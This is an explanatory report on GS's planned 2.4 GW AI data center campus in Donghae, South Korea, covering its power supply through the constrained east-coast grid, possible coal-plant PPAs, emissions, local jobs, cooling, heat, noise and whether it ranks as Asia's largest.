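The Donghae campus would probably get much of its electricity from coal, at least in its first years, because coal plants have most of the unused generating capacity on that coast. GS has not announced a supplier, and Voltgrid News found no report of which transmission upgrade the 1.2 GW due in 2029 would need.

### Plenty of power plants, too few lines

*Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift* (Won, 2026) reports that the country's large power plants are often far from its cities and that new transmission lines have been slow to arrive. It projects a 50% supply deficit in Seoul by 2050. The consultancy PwC Korea calls this kind of problem a grid bottleneck, meaning there is enough electricity but too few lines to move it.

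The east coast has one of the worst transmission bottlenecks. The eight reactors of the Hanul nuclear plant in Uljin, down the coast from Donghae, can produce about 8.7 GW. Four large coal plants between Gangneung and Samcheok, including the one beside the GS site, add about 7.4 GW. In the mid-2020s the lines out of the region could carry only about 11 GW, roughly 5 GW less than these plants could produce at full output.

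Grid operators keep transmission lines below their physical limit because if one line fails, its power shifts at once to the others. To do this, they hold back some of the plants. They generally run the reactors first, since nuclear fuel is cheap and reactors are hard to turn up and down, so the coal plants take most of the cuts. That is why GS's facilities near the site were running at only 30% of capacity in July, as w.media reported.

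The planned remedy is a pair of high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links from the coast to the Seoul area, with a combined capacity of 8 GW. Direct current loses less energy over long distances, but it needs a large converter station at each end. KEPCO aimed to finish the project in 2019, but opposition along the route and near the converter stations delayed it for years. In 2024 the city of Hanam, east of Seoul, refused permits for one of the stations, and an appeals commission later overruled the city.

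KEPCO was still adjusting the plans in 2026. A notice from the climate ministry, 기후에너지환경부 (2026), lists official decisions, dated from October 2022 to June 2026, on sections of the link to Sin-Gapyeong, northeast of Seoul. The list shows that one line can need many separate approvals. It doesn't show how much of the line is finished, because such changes can be minor.

A large user on the coast would avoid the bottleneck because its electricity wouldn't have to cross the mountains to Seoul. GS's first phase would use about a quarter of the 5 GW, and the full campus about half. Kim reported that KEPCO supports the idea in principle and told Gangwon Province in September that it wanted to apply the rule that electricity should be generated and used locally.

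The argument is strongest while the new links are unfinished. Once they open, the coal plants can sell more power to Seoul, and a buyer in Donghae will have to compete for it. GS plans to open the campus between 2028 and 2030, so the surplus that attracted the company may be shrinking by the time the larger buildings are ready.

### How the power would reach the site

Even with a surplus on the coast, 1.2 GW may not be available at the site, because the electricity has to pass through a substation with enough transformers and switchgear, and then through cables to the campus. The first phase would use more than the full output of Hanul 6, a 1,000 MW-class reactor that took six years and three months to build, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Number of Data Centers... Soaring Electricity Consumption*. GS wants to connect that much demand in about three years.

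In early September, 이 said the province plans to supply the campus in stages through the Donghae and Bukpyeong substations. GS's construction schedule determines how much power the site will need at each point, though the province's supply stages may not match GS's construction stages.

| GS's building stage | Added load | Needed by | Supply arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 100 MW | Second quarter of 2028 | Grid assessment finished; underground line from Bukpyeong under a provisional contract |
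| Rest of the first phase | 1,100 MW | In stages, by the end of 2029 | Province's proposal to use both substations; MOU with KEPCO; no funded grid upgrade announced |
| Second phase | 1,200 MW | 2030, according to one newspaper | None announced |

The first 100 MW will probably come through the Bukpyeong substation, since GS has designed an underground transmission line from there to the data center, as 장 reported. This line is the most advanced part of the supply plan. It appears to be part of GS E&C's provisional contract from October.

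GS E&C expects to finish that work on December 31, 2028, at least six months after the first building is due. It may plan to switch on one circuit early and complete the rest later, which would be normal for a project built in stages. Otherwise, the first building could be ready months before it has its full power supply.

KEPCO normally serves customers of up to 400 MW at 154 kilovolts and requires bigger ones to connect at 345 kilovolts or more, the voltage of the main grid. The first 100 MW is well under that limit, but the 700 MW planned for the Bukpyeong plot would need the higher voltage unless KEPCO treats the buildings as separate customers. This may be one reason the province wants to use two substations.

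GS is paying for its own link to the grid, but the contract for that link doesn't cover any reinforcement KEPCO may need on its side of the substation. The province's MOU with KEPCO promises cooperation on such work, but Kim's account of the MOU includes no capacity, completion date or budget.

KEPCO has gone further for the chip factories in the southwest, signing an agreement on August 12 to supply them with 3 GW from 2029, with two new substations, according to Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029*. It plans to supply the region's industrial complexes with more than 6 GW as it builds more facilities. A similar agreement for Donghae would be much better evidence that GS can open 1.2 GW in 2029 than the building permit for the first 100 MW.

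In the autumn, the national government was still working out how to power the campus. Edaily reported on October 20 that officials had checked the project's progress and its power and water supply, and looked at ways to secure the power infrastructure. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, also toured LS Cable & System's Donghae factory, which makes high-voltage undersea cables. GS broke ground less than six weeks later. The timing suggests the government was content to let the 100 MW go ahead while it looked for a way to supply the rest.

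### How a transmission-constraint PPA works

South Korean power plants usually sell their electricity into a wholesale market, and KEPCO buys it there and resells it to customers. A power purchase agreement (PPA) lets a user buy from a particular generator instead. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Study on a Korea-Specific Nuclear PPA Model* that these contracts have spread mainly because companies want renewable electricity. South Korea's direct PPAs also began with renewables.

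A transmission-constraint PPA is instead meant to sell electricity locally when the grid can't carry it away. An amendment to the Electricity Business Act that took effect on August 7, 2024, allows PPAs in areas with limited transmission, according to Shin & Kim. These PPAs aren't limited to wind and solar power, so they are more useful to GS than the special act for AI data centers, whose direct-sales provision covers only renewable producers.

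Suppose GS used one in Donghae. The seller could be GS Donghae Electric Power, and the buyer either GS AI Infrastructure or a tenant. The plant would first have to qualify as one whose output the lines restrict. The two sides would then agree on the volume, price and length of the contract. When the campus needed power, the plant would burn more coal and feed the extra electricity into the local grid, and the campus would draw the same amount through its substation. Meters at both ends would record how much the plant delivered and how much the campus used in each period.

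The two amounts would rarely match exactly. Under direct PPAs, the user normally buys any shortfall from KEPCO or the market, and also pays to use KEPCO's wires. The campus would need this backup even if the plant were contracted to supply all its electricity, because power plants break down and close for maintenance.

The plant and the campus would negotiate the price. The plant needs at least enough to cover its extra fuel and other running costs, or it would do better to stay idle. The campus won't pay more than KEPCO's tariff minus the cost of using the wires. An idle plant has a weak bargaining position, so the campus might get a discount, though this would probably shrink when the HVDC links open and the plant gains other customers. The special tariff that the government has promised to AI data centers would also lower the most that GS or a tenant would agree to pay.

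At an assumed round price of 150 won per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the first phase would cost about 1.6 trillion won a year if it ran constantly. That is more than the 1.24 trillion won a year of loan payments in the earlier example. A discount of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would save 105 billion won a year.

GS would be on both sides of such a contract. A low price would move profit from its power company to its data center company, and a high price would do the reverse. Much of that would cancel out for the group as a whole, but not for tenants, who usually pay the electricity bill, or for outside investors who own part of only one of the two companies. Lenders to the power company would also want to know why it was selling cheaply to an affiliate.

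Some people in the industry want the government to go further. Digital Today reported a proposal to allow direct PPAs between AI data centers outside the capital region and nearby generators, and to cut their transmission fees sharply. Participants in a National Assembly seminar also argued for wider PPAs, and Bizhankook linked the growing demand for them to foreign technology companies' deals with nuclear power firms. Lower fees would be fair to the extent that a nearby user needs less of the grid. But if the campus relies on KEPCO for backup, someone must pay for the capacity that KEPCO has to keep ready all year.

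GS has not announced a transmission-constraint PPA or an application to use one. 이 asked in a September headline whether such a contract could solve the campus's power problem, and neither GS nor the province answered that question at the groundbreaking.

### Will the coal plant next door supply the campus?

Baxtel lists GS Donghae Electric Power's coal-fired Bukpyeong plant as the campus's direct supplier. The plant has two 595 MW units, which began operating in 2017. Baxtel says the arrangement would earn money from capacity that transmission limits leave idle.

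The evidence from GS and the province points to a connection through the public grid, though supplying the campus directly from the coal plant would make commercial sense. The only supply line GS has described starts at the Bukpyeong substation, and the province's plan relies on that substation and the one at Donghae. The reasons 배 reported for choosing the site don't single out the coal plant either.

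"Directly" could mean a private cable from the plant to the campus, but there is no public evidence of one. It could also mean a PPA that uses KEPCO's wires, which would fit the known facts but is unconfirmed. Baxtel's entry may state a reasonable guess as fact.

The distinction affects emissions accounting more than actual emissions. Electricity in a shared grid can't be traced to one plant. When a new user adds demand, another plant has to generate more, and because the reactors on this coast already run as much as they can, that is usually a coal plant. Even if GS signed a contract with the Hanul nuclear plant, the campus would cause more coal burning while the bottleneck lasted, because the reactors would produce no more than before.

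The plant could not supply the whole first phase alone. At full power all year, it would generate 10.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). Maintenance would reduce that, and a coal plant uses around 5% of its output to run its own fans, pumps and filters, so it could realistically supply at most about 8.5 TWh a year.

The plant runs at 30% of capacity and delivers about 3 TWh a year to the grid. Its spare output is around 5.5 TWh a year, equal to a constant supply of some 630 MW, which is a little less than the capacity GS plans to build on the Bukpyeong plot. To give the campus more, the plant would have to stop serving its present customers, and other power stations would have to supply them instead.

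### How much electricity, and how much carbon?

If the campus ran constantly at its planned capacity, it would use:

1.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 TWh a year for the first phase

2.4 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 21 TWh a year for both phases

South Korea uses roughly 550 TWh a year, so these amounts are about 1.9% and 3.8% of national demand. The table shows each stage alongside the Bukpyeong plant's theoretical maximum. The emissions estimates are based on an assumed rate of 0.85 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is typical for a modern coal plant.

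| Part of the campus | Electricity per year | Share of the plant's theoretical maximum | Carbon dioxide, if all from coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part, 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 8% | 0.7 million tons |
| Bukpyeong plot, 700 MW | 6.1 TWh | 59% | 5.2 million tons |
| First phase, 1.2 GW | 10.5 TWh | 101% | 8.9 million tons |
| Full campus, 2.4 GW | 21 TWh | 202% | 17.9 million tons |

South Korea emits just under 700 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, so the first phase would add about 1.3%, and the full campus about 2.6%. If GS's gigawatt figures refer to IT load and the PUE is 1.3, electricity use and emissions would both be 30% higher.

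Constant use at full capacity is an upper limit. According to Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*, the government's electricity plan put the consumption of all South Korean data centers at 8.2 TWh in 2025. KEPCO had contracted to supply them with up to 2.5 GW in 2024, so on average they were using less than 40% of the power they had reserved. AI data centers should come much closer to their limit, because idle GPUs are expensive. At 80% of capacity, the first phase would use 8.4 TWh a year, about the most that the Bukpyeong plant could deliver.

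The all-coal assumption is also temporary. While the lines are full, each extra megawatt-hour used in Donghae probably comes from coal. After the HVDC links open, the same coal plants could send their electricity to Seoul and replace gas plants there. If the campus used that electricity instead, the gas plants would have to keep running, so the extra emissions would be those of gas, about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. The first phase would then add around 4.2 million tons a year, less than half the coal estimate. The gas estimate is rougher because it depends on how full the new links are and which plants run at each hour.

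The campus is also large compared with the data center demand the government had planned for. Its first phase could use more electricity than all of the country's data centers were expected to use in 2025. The full campus could use 70% of the 30 TWh that the government's plan allowed for all data centers in 2038. The government finished that plan before it announced the megaprojects. Their 18.4 GW of data centers could use up to 161 TWh a year, more than five times the 2038 figure. Including chip factories, the projects could add demand equal to nearly half of the country's current power generation, according to a forecast that ZDNet Korea reported in August. South Korea will need a new plan for power plants and lines if the companies build even half of what they have promised.

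### What happens when coal power ends?

In November 2025 South Korea joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments and other organizations that want to end coal power. The government said it would close 40 of the country's 61 coal units by 2040 and decide later what to do with the other 21, which are newer and would reach the end of a normal 30-year life after 2040. The two units at Bukpyeong would reach that age in 2047, so they should be among the 21.

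The policy therefore doesn't stop the plant from supplying a campus that opens between 2028 and 2030. A tenant that moved in during 2029 on a lease of six to ten years, as is typical of Anthropic's contracts, would leave or renew before 2040. But a 15-year loan that began in the same year would run until 2044, and the buildings could last longer. Lenders would have to ask where the electricity would come from in the loan's last years and what it would cost.

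Nuclear power is the obvious successor on this coast. Two more reactors at Hanul, due in the early 2030s, will add about 2.8 GW, slightly more than the full campus would need. But KEPCO has other uses for that power, and South Korea has no established way for a company to buy electricity directly from a reactor. Lee and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute studied foreign contracts to propose a way to do so.

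GS could lose customers well before 2040 if it relies on coal power. Many large technology companies have promised to use renewable or carbon-free electricity, and a PPA with a coal plant would make those promises harder to keep. A tenant could buy renewable certificates or sign a separate contract with a wind farm elsewhere, but neither would change which east coast plant generated more power while the transmission lines were full. A tenant concerned about its reputation might also struggle to justify operating beside a coal plant.

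### Objections to the supply plan

Critics of the data center project object to its dependence on fossil fuels. Besides carbon dioxide, coal and gas plants release fine particles and nitrogen oxides. 손 cites Michael Cork, a Harvard public health researcher, who estimated that particle pollution from one data center in Virginia could cause $53 million to $99 million of health damage a year, including three to seven early deaths. That center's power equipment and surroundings differ from Donghae's, so the figure can't be scaled up to estimate the campus's health damage, but it shows that the cost can be large enough to consider in the decision.

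The usual reply is that the campus would only make better use of the Bukpyeong plant, which already exists. This makes financial sense but is a weak answer to concerns about pollution, because a plant running at 30% of capacity emits roughly a third of what it would at 90%, and local people have benefited from the lower emissions. A stronger reply is that the servers would use electricity wherever they were built, and much of Asia's power comes from coal. That reply is weaker if Anthropic or another tenant would otherwise choose a place with cleaner power.

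Reliability is a separate concern. If one of the Bukpyeong units failed, the area would lose 595 MW at once, and the grid would have to replace it within seconds. The campus could also cause a sudden surplus. Data centers often switch to batteries when the voltage dips, to protect their computers, and if the whole 1.2 GW campus did so at once, the grid would have more power than it needed. Grid operators would find that surplus hard to absorb because the coast already has more power than its lines can carry.

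Ha Jung-woo acknowledged part of this problem in a September speech. He said that investments in power plants, power lines, energy storage and backup power had to be made together, and that measures to stabilize the local grid should be a condition for building data centers (최, 2026, *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"*). Neither GS nor the government has published such conditions for Donghae.

Data centers can also help the grid by computing less when power is short. Park's *Flexibility of Data Centers in Load-Concentrated Grids* models how this flexibility and the choice of site affect a power system like South Korea's. According to the abstract, data center growth around Seoul worsens congestion and raises costs, which supports building elsewhere. But tenants may not want to compute less. GS estimates that GPUs and other equipment cost 37.5 billion won per megawatt, or 7.5 billion a year if the equipment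 lasts five years. A year's electricity for each megawatt costs about 1.3 billion at 150 won per kilowatt-hour. A tenant that switched off its computers for an hour would waste almost six times as much in equipment as it saved in power, so the grid operator would have to pay tenants well to do it.

The last dispute is over who pays for the grid. KEPCO has more than 200 trillion won of debt, according to *Why Kepco wants five years of chipmakers' power bills upfront* (Jo, 2026). It also faces a 15-year grid construction program that will cost 72.8 trillion won and increase the country's transmission lines by 72%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even an Oversupply of GPUs Is Useless Without Power*. If KEPCO reinforced the grid around Donghae for 1.2 GW and GS then stopped at 100 MW, other electricity customers would pay most of the cost.

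KEPCO has reason to worry about demand that never appears. *AIDC·반도체 산단에 '전력 허수 경보'* (김, 2026) reports that developers had applied for 49.4 GW of power for 732 new data centers by 2029, but that an audit at KEPCO found 67.7% of the notices of planned electricity use were phantom demand. Unlike most of those applicants, GS has at least started building.

Supporters of the site reply that a campus near the power plants needs far less new transmission than one near Seoul. This is true of long-distance lines, and it is the best cost argument for Donghae. The campus would still need local substations and backup capacity, and KEPCO could ask GS to share the risk. KEPCO has already asked chipmakers to pay five years of electricity bills in advance. At 150 won per kilowatt-hour, the same prepayment for the first phase would come to 7.9 trillion won, more than half of what GS expects to spend on the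 facilities.

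## What will it mean for the people of Donghae?

The first phase of the campus would bring Donghae, a city of fewer than 90,000 people, about three years of construction work and up to about 1,000 lasting jobs. GS and the province have promised local people a share of both, but have not said how large. The cooling equipment could also produce noise and heat, which are probably manageable for the first 100 MW but would grow as GS adds buildings.

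### How many jobs?

GS estimates that the first phase will need about 70,000 workers cumulatively during construction and about 1,000 direct and indirect workers once it is running, 장 reported. The province estimates that it will need several hundred to about 1,000 workers once it is running, according to 배.

The 70,000 is a cumulative count of workers over the whole construction period, not a number of jobs, so one electrician can appear in it many times. Neither GS nor the province has said whether the unit is a day of work, a month of work or a person. The table shows the average workforce under each reading, assuming construction lasts 37 months, until the end of 2029, with 25 working days a month.

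| What the 70,000 might count | Average number of people at work |
|---|---|
| Days of work | 76 |
| Months of work | 1,900 |
| People who each stay three months | 5,700 |
| People who each stay six months | 11,400 |

The first reading is far too low for a project that costs 15 trillion won. A workforce of a few thousand seems most likely, partly because Louisiana's state government expected a peak of 5,000 construction workers for a very large data center that Meta is building there. These workers would fill many of Donghae's guesthouses and restaurants, but most would leave when construction ended.

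The Louisiana project also offers a comparison for lasting jobs. When announcing the project in December 2024, the state put the investment at $10 billion and expected 500 direct jobs and more than 1,000 indirect ones.

| Project | Investment | Lasting jobs, direct and indirect | Jobs per trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donghae first phase, facilities only | 15 trillion won | Up to about 1,000 | 67 |
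| Donghae first phase, with half of GS's equipment estimate | 60 trillion won | Up to about 1,000 | 17 |
| Meta in Louisiana, original plan | $10 billion (13.4 trillion won) | About 1,500 | 112 |

Counting only spending on facilities, GS expects about 40% fewer jobs per won than Louisiana did. But Louisiana may have defined indirect jobs more broadly, and it is unclear how much of the $10 billion was for servers. Both projects would create few jobs for their cost, because computers need little attention once they are running. Most of the work is maintaining power and cooling equipment, replacing failed parts and guarding the site. GS would spend 15 billion won on facilities for each lasting job.

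GS also hopes suppliers and IT service companies will move to the area. Maintenance firms have a good reason to be nearby, but companies that use the campus's computing power don't.

In August, Governor Woo dismissed doubts about the benefits, arguing that filling empty land was already a gain, according to Herald Business's *우상호 AI데이터센터 이익 회의론, 역기능론 일축* (2026). That is a fair point if the plot would otherwise have stayed empty. The argument is weaker for electricity, because a factory that employed more people per megawatt might one day need the same grid connection.

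### What GS and the province have promised

During construction of the first phase, local workers are to fill at least "a certain proportion" of jobs in security, cleaning, general services, traffic signaling and skilled trades, 배 reported. After the buildings open, local residents and specialists are to get priority for jobs in operations and property management. GS and the province will also encourage construction workers to use Donghae's shops and lodging.

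GS and the province plan data center courses with Kangwon National University, Hallym University and Catholic Kwandong University. GS specialists would help design the curriculum, give lectures, mentor students and run practical training, and the courses would be linked to hiring. The training may be the most useful of the promises, because the better-paid jobs need skills that few people in a small city already have. The first building opens in 2028, so the universities would have to start soon to train anyone for it.

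None of these promises appears binding. Neither 배 nor 장 mentions a percentage, a deadline or a penalty, and nobody can check whether GS has met "a certain proportion" without knowing the number. GS and the city have set up a consultative body to discuss local hiring and business, and that body could agree on a percentage.

The province has some reason to press for firmer terms, because it will need a plan for winning residents' acceptance if it applies to become a special zone. GS still needs building permits from the city for most of the campus, but the city generally can't refuse a permit just because it wants more local hiring.

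At the groundbreaking, neither GS nor the province gave a figure for tax income. South Korean cities tax land and buildings but not servers, so the equipment, three-quarters of the possible 120 trillion won, would add nothing to Donghae's property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, by contrast, gets a large part of its revenue from taxing the computers in its data centers. Donghae would also receive a share of local income tax on the operator's profits, but GS AI Infrastructure may not make any for years while it repays its loans.

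The Bukpyeong coal plant next door could bring the city a little more tax revenue. South Korea charges thermal power plants a local tax of 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour. If the plant sold all of its spare 5.5 TWh a year, it would pay an extra 3.3 billion won, most of which would go to the city. The extra generation would also expose residents to more air pollution.

### How will GS cool the buildings?

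GS has not announced a cooling design for the first building. The best clue is a lecture in Donghae on November 6, where the topics included heat from air cooling, according to Newspim's *동해 AI데이터센터 경제효과는…열섬·저주파 소음 검증 과제* (2026). This suggests that people in the city expect an air-cooled building.

"Air-cooled" can also refer to either how heat moves from the chips to the building's cooling system or how it moves from the building to the outdoors. A data center can use liquid for the first step and air for the second, so a building with liquid-cooled GPUs may still have rows of large fans outside.

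Inside a data center, fans traditionally blow cold air through the servers. Liquid cooling instead pumps coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. 최 (2026), in *[르포] "수랭식으로 AIDC 전력 소비 13.9% 줄여"⋯'NHN 팩토리X 서울' 가보니*, describes a center in Seoul that cools 7,656 Nvidia B200 GPUs this way. NHN Cloud, which runs it, says each server uses 12.3 kilowatts, about 14% less than the 14.3 it would use with air cooling. It also says liquid cooling lowers the servers' noise from 90–110 decibels to 60–70.

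These figures come from the operator and describe the inside of the hall. They matter more to technicians than to neighbors, who mostly hear the outdoor equipment. A tenant might also use the saved power to run more GPUs, in which case the campus would give off just as much heat.

GS E&C is working on a third indoor method, immersion cooling, in which operators submerge whole servers in oil that does not conduct electricity. It signed an MOU with LG Electronics and the cooling company GRC on October 13, according to 나 (2026), in *GS건설, '고성능 AI데이터센터' 액침냉각 기술개발 협력*. GS E&C will use a test facility to study the layout, the weight on the floors, the pipes and the space maintenance crews need. The agreement does not mention Donghae, and the partners are still developing the technology, so immersion cooling is unlikely to be used in a building due in the second quarter of 2028.

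The second step, getting the heat out of the building, matters more to residents.

| How heat leaves the building | Fresh water | Noise outdoors | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers: fans blow air over sealed pipes | Very little after filling | Many large fans | Air around the site |
| Cooling towers: some of the water evaporates | A lot | Fans and falling water | Air, mostly as water vapor |
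| Seawater: pumps send it through heat exchangers | Very little | Mainly pumps, which can be indoors | The sea |

Evaporating a ton of water removes about 0.7 megawatt-hours of heat. If the first 100 MW ran constantly and got rid of all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 3,500 tons of water a day, about as much as 12,000 South Koreans use at home. The whole first phase would evaporate about 42,000 tons a day, more than all of Donghae's households use. In July, the magazine Hankyoreh 21 listed groundwater shortages, noise and vibration among its objections to the data center boom.

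Dry coolers would avoid almost all of that water use, as would the waterless system that LG exhibited at the groundbreaking. But dry coolers work worst on the hottest days, so the building would need more electricity for fans and chillers just when the grid is under strain.

Cooling with seawater would use little fresh water and keep most of the heat out of the city's air, but GS has only raised it as an option to study. Removing 100 MW of heat would take about 3.5 cubic meters of seawater per second if the water warmed by 7°C, and the first phase would need about 43 cubic meters per second. The pumps would draw in fish eggs and larvae, and the warm discharge could affect fishing grounds near the outlet. The coal plants on this coast already discharge warm water, so an assessment would have to consider the combined effect. Seawater also corrodes metal and carries organisms that clog pipes,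 which makes the system more expensive to build and maintain.

### Could the campus warm the neighborhood?

The November 6 lecture, which Democratic Party members of the city council organized at a Donghae library, covered the project's economic effects as well as heat islands and low-frequency noise. A heat island is an area warmer than its surroundings, usually because of its buildings, pavement and waste heat. Edaily reported in July that a series of studies had found very large data centers could raise nearby temperatures.

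The concern is physically sound. If GS builds 700 MW on the 264,000-square-meter plot, the site will give off about 2,700 watts of heat per square meter at full power, compared with about 1,000 watts per square meter from strong midday sunshine.

How much the air warms depends mainly on the wind and on how high the heat rises. A rough estimate is possible for a wind of 3 meters per second crossing a site 500 meters wide. If the heat mixes evenly into the lowest 100 meters of air, it takes about 180 MW to warm the passing air by 1°C:

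100 MW ÷ 180 MW per °C ≈ 0.6°C for the first part

700 MW ÷ 180 MW per °C ≈ 3.9°C for the whole plot

These figures are for air as it leaves the site, and they would fall with distance. Warm air also rises, so the effect near the ground could be much smaller, though it could be larger on a calm summer night. The first building by itself is unlikely to have a noticeable effect a kilometer away, but the effect of 700 MW with dry coolers should be modeled using local wind data. On this coast, the direction of the sea breeze could determine which neighborhoods get the warm air.

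### How loud will it be?

Noise is probably the most serious everyday concern. Outdoor fans run day and night, transformers hum, and backup generators are loud during tests. Much of this sound is low-pitched, so it passes through walls and windows more easily than high-pitched sound. The usual decibel measure gives low-pitched sound little weight because human ears are less sensitive to it, so a site can meet an ordinary noise limit while people indoors still hear a constant hum.

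There is good evidence that low-frequency noise can disturb sleep and cause annoyance, but much weaker evidence that it causes disease at the levels found near data centers. South Korea has had a guideline for low-frequency noise from equipment such as fans and generators since 2018, so the city doesn't have to invent a way to measure it.

The noise would also increase as the campus grew. Seven identical buildings at the same distance produce about 8.5 decibels more than one, which most people would hear as a little less than twice as loud. The first 100 MW could therefore pass a noise check that the full campus would fail. Quieter fans, barriers and a sensible layout can reduce the noise, and all are cheaper to include in the design than to add later.

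The batteries and fuel used for backup power also raise a safety question. NHN's center in Seoul has batteries that last at least 10 minutes and enough generator fuel for about 66 hours, 최 reported. Supplying 100 MW at Donghae for that long would take roughly 1.7 million liters of diesel. GS may choose a smaller reserve, but firefighters will need to know how much fuel and how many batteries are on the site. The city's report on the campus to the city council on November 19 focused on residents' safety, according to Newspim.

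### Electromagnetic fields and the rerouted line

Residents have less reason to worry about electromagnetic fields. Cables and transformers produce magnetic fields, but these weaken quickly with distance, and the fields from servers are negligible outside the building. South Korea has had repeated disputes over the issue. KED Global's *Korea internet data center construction faces health issue* (2023) reported that fears about electromagnetic fields had delayed new data centers, although experts saw few harms.

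The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic" because some studies found slightly more childhood leukemia in homes with unusually strong average fields, above about 0.3 to 0.4 microteslas. Researchers have not shown that the fields cause the disease. Directly above a buried high-voltage cable, the field can be a few microteslas, which is above the range in those studies but far below South Korea's limit of 83.3. It usually falls to a small fraction of that strength within about ten meters. The route of the power line therefore affects residents' exposure more than the data center building does. The city could largely establish how much exposure the project adds by measuring the field along the route before and after GS switches on the power.

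After hearing residents' views, GS redesigned the underground line to go around the Bukpyeong five-day market, 장 reported. This is the clearest case so far of residents changing the project. The market, which opens every fifth day, is one of the best-known traditional markets in the region. The detour spares its traders months of digging in the street and keeps the cable away from the crowds.

### What residents asked for

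GS held a briefing for residents at the city's lifelong learning center on November 20, eight days before the groundbreaking. The company presented its plan to build in stages, its measures against noise and electromagnetic fields, and ways to use local resources. Residents wanted environmental checks that reflect the size of the whole project, and more specific plans for local hiring, according to Newspim's *동해 GS AI데이터센터 설명회* (2026).

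The first request is reasonable, since noise, heat and water use all depend on how much GS builds. GS could model the full 700 MW at Bukpyeong now. It can't model the other 1.7 GW until it chooses the land, but it could promise to repeat the assessment for all the sites combined before it starts building there. GS has said it will keep checking the effects on the environment and on residents' lives. To tell what the campus changed, someone will need to measure noise and temperature before the first building opens.

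The briefing came too late for residents to influence the building permit, which the city had issued in October. They can still influence the later buildings, which would produce most of the noise and heat.

Donghae's residents have also lived with heavy industry. 함 reported that in October Lee Dong-ho, a provincial council member from Donghae, called for support for the city because its people had put up with environmental burdens for the sake of the national and provincial economies.

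Opposition has been stronger elsewhere. In Geumcheon, a district of Seoul, about 20 people were protesting outside the district office every morning in October, according to The Korea Times' *[WEEKENDER] 'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026). In Effingham County, Georgia, more than 500 people filled a meeting about OpenAI's planned $20 billion data center campus while hundreds more protested outside, according to Effingham Herald's *Hundreds Pack OpenAI Data Center Meeting in Effingham*. The Current's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026) reports that many residents distrusted the project because officials had announced it before the public could comment.

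Public debate in Donghae has so far been more about conditions for the project than about stopping it. A guest column in Newspim on November 5 welcomed the prospect of new industry and jobs. The Georgia dispute suggests that GS could lose some of this goodwill if it presents the later buildings to residents only after the city has approved them.

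## Is it Asia's biggest AI data center?

The Donghae campus is not Asia's biggest AI data center today, since no part of it is running. The 100 MW under construction is also small compared with projects in China and the Gulf. GS's full 2.4 GW plan is among the largest in Asia, but a campus in Abu Dhabi is planned to be more than twice that size, and two other Asian proposals have been put at 3 GW.

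### Where the claim comes from

In its statement on the groundbreaking, the presidential office said the project would "become Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Herald. In the same report, Yonhap itself said the campus would be "one of Asia's largest AI infrastructure complexes" once GS completes it.

Some Korean coverage left out that condition. In describing the ceremony, 배 followed the province's account and called the data center Asia's largest. 최 wrote in the trade daily Electronic Times, without attribution, that GS's planned 2.4 GW was the largest in Asia.

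장 makes a narrower claim, describing the 2.4 GW as Asia's largest *danil gijun*, roughly "counted as a single one". The phrase may come from GS's own material, since the rest of 장's article follows the company's account closely. It probably means a single site or project, which would rule out comparisons with groups of separate data centers, such as the 15 GW that SK plans around South Korea.

None of these accounts names a ranking, a rival or a way of measuring size.

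Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites worldwide by estimated IT load, but it doesn't settle whether Donghae is Asia's biggest. The research group bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company documents. The five largest planned sites in the ranking are all in the United States. Donghae could not have qualified for the November 6 update, because Epoch AI includes planned data centers only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of being finished.

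### The main rivals

The largest is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned 5 GW. Its backers presented it in 2025 as the largest AI data center complex outside the United States, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi*. The campus covers 19.2 square kilometers, more than 70 times the area of GS's Bukpyeong plot, and over 5,000 people were working there in December 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

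The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW. In May 2026, the UAE said that part would open soon and that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction on November 18 and projected that it would reach 1 GW of IT load in early 2028.

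The other 4 GW in Abu Dhabi is much less certain. In 2025, G42 was still discussing it with American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

The Indian conglomerate Reliance is building data centers at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Reliance planned 3 GW there, but the parts with dates are far smaller. Reliance expected to commission the first 120 MW by the end of 2026, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). In June, it agreed to deliver 168 MW within two years and lease capacity there to Meta, which has an option to expand, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). If these are separate buildings, they total 288 MW, about a tenth of the reported plan.

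Google's Indian project is in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In October 2025 the company announced that it would invest about $15 billion over five years and start with about 1 GW of capacity. Plans at the time called for three sites around the city.

China has the largest operating campuses in this comparison. One is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where the data center company VNET has an estimated 221 MW of IT load in operation. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that this will reach 700 MW in the second half of 2027 or soon after. Satellite images show more buildings under construction, including two at the foundation stage that the projection leaves out. VNET plans a total of 10 GW across three clusters by 2036.

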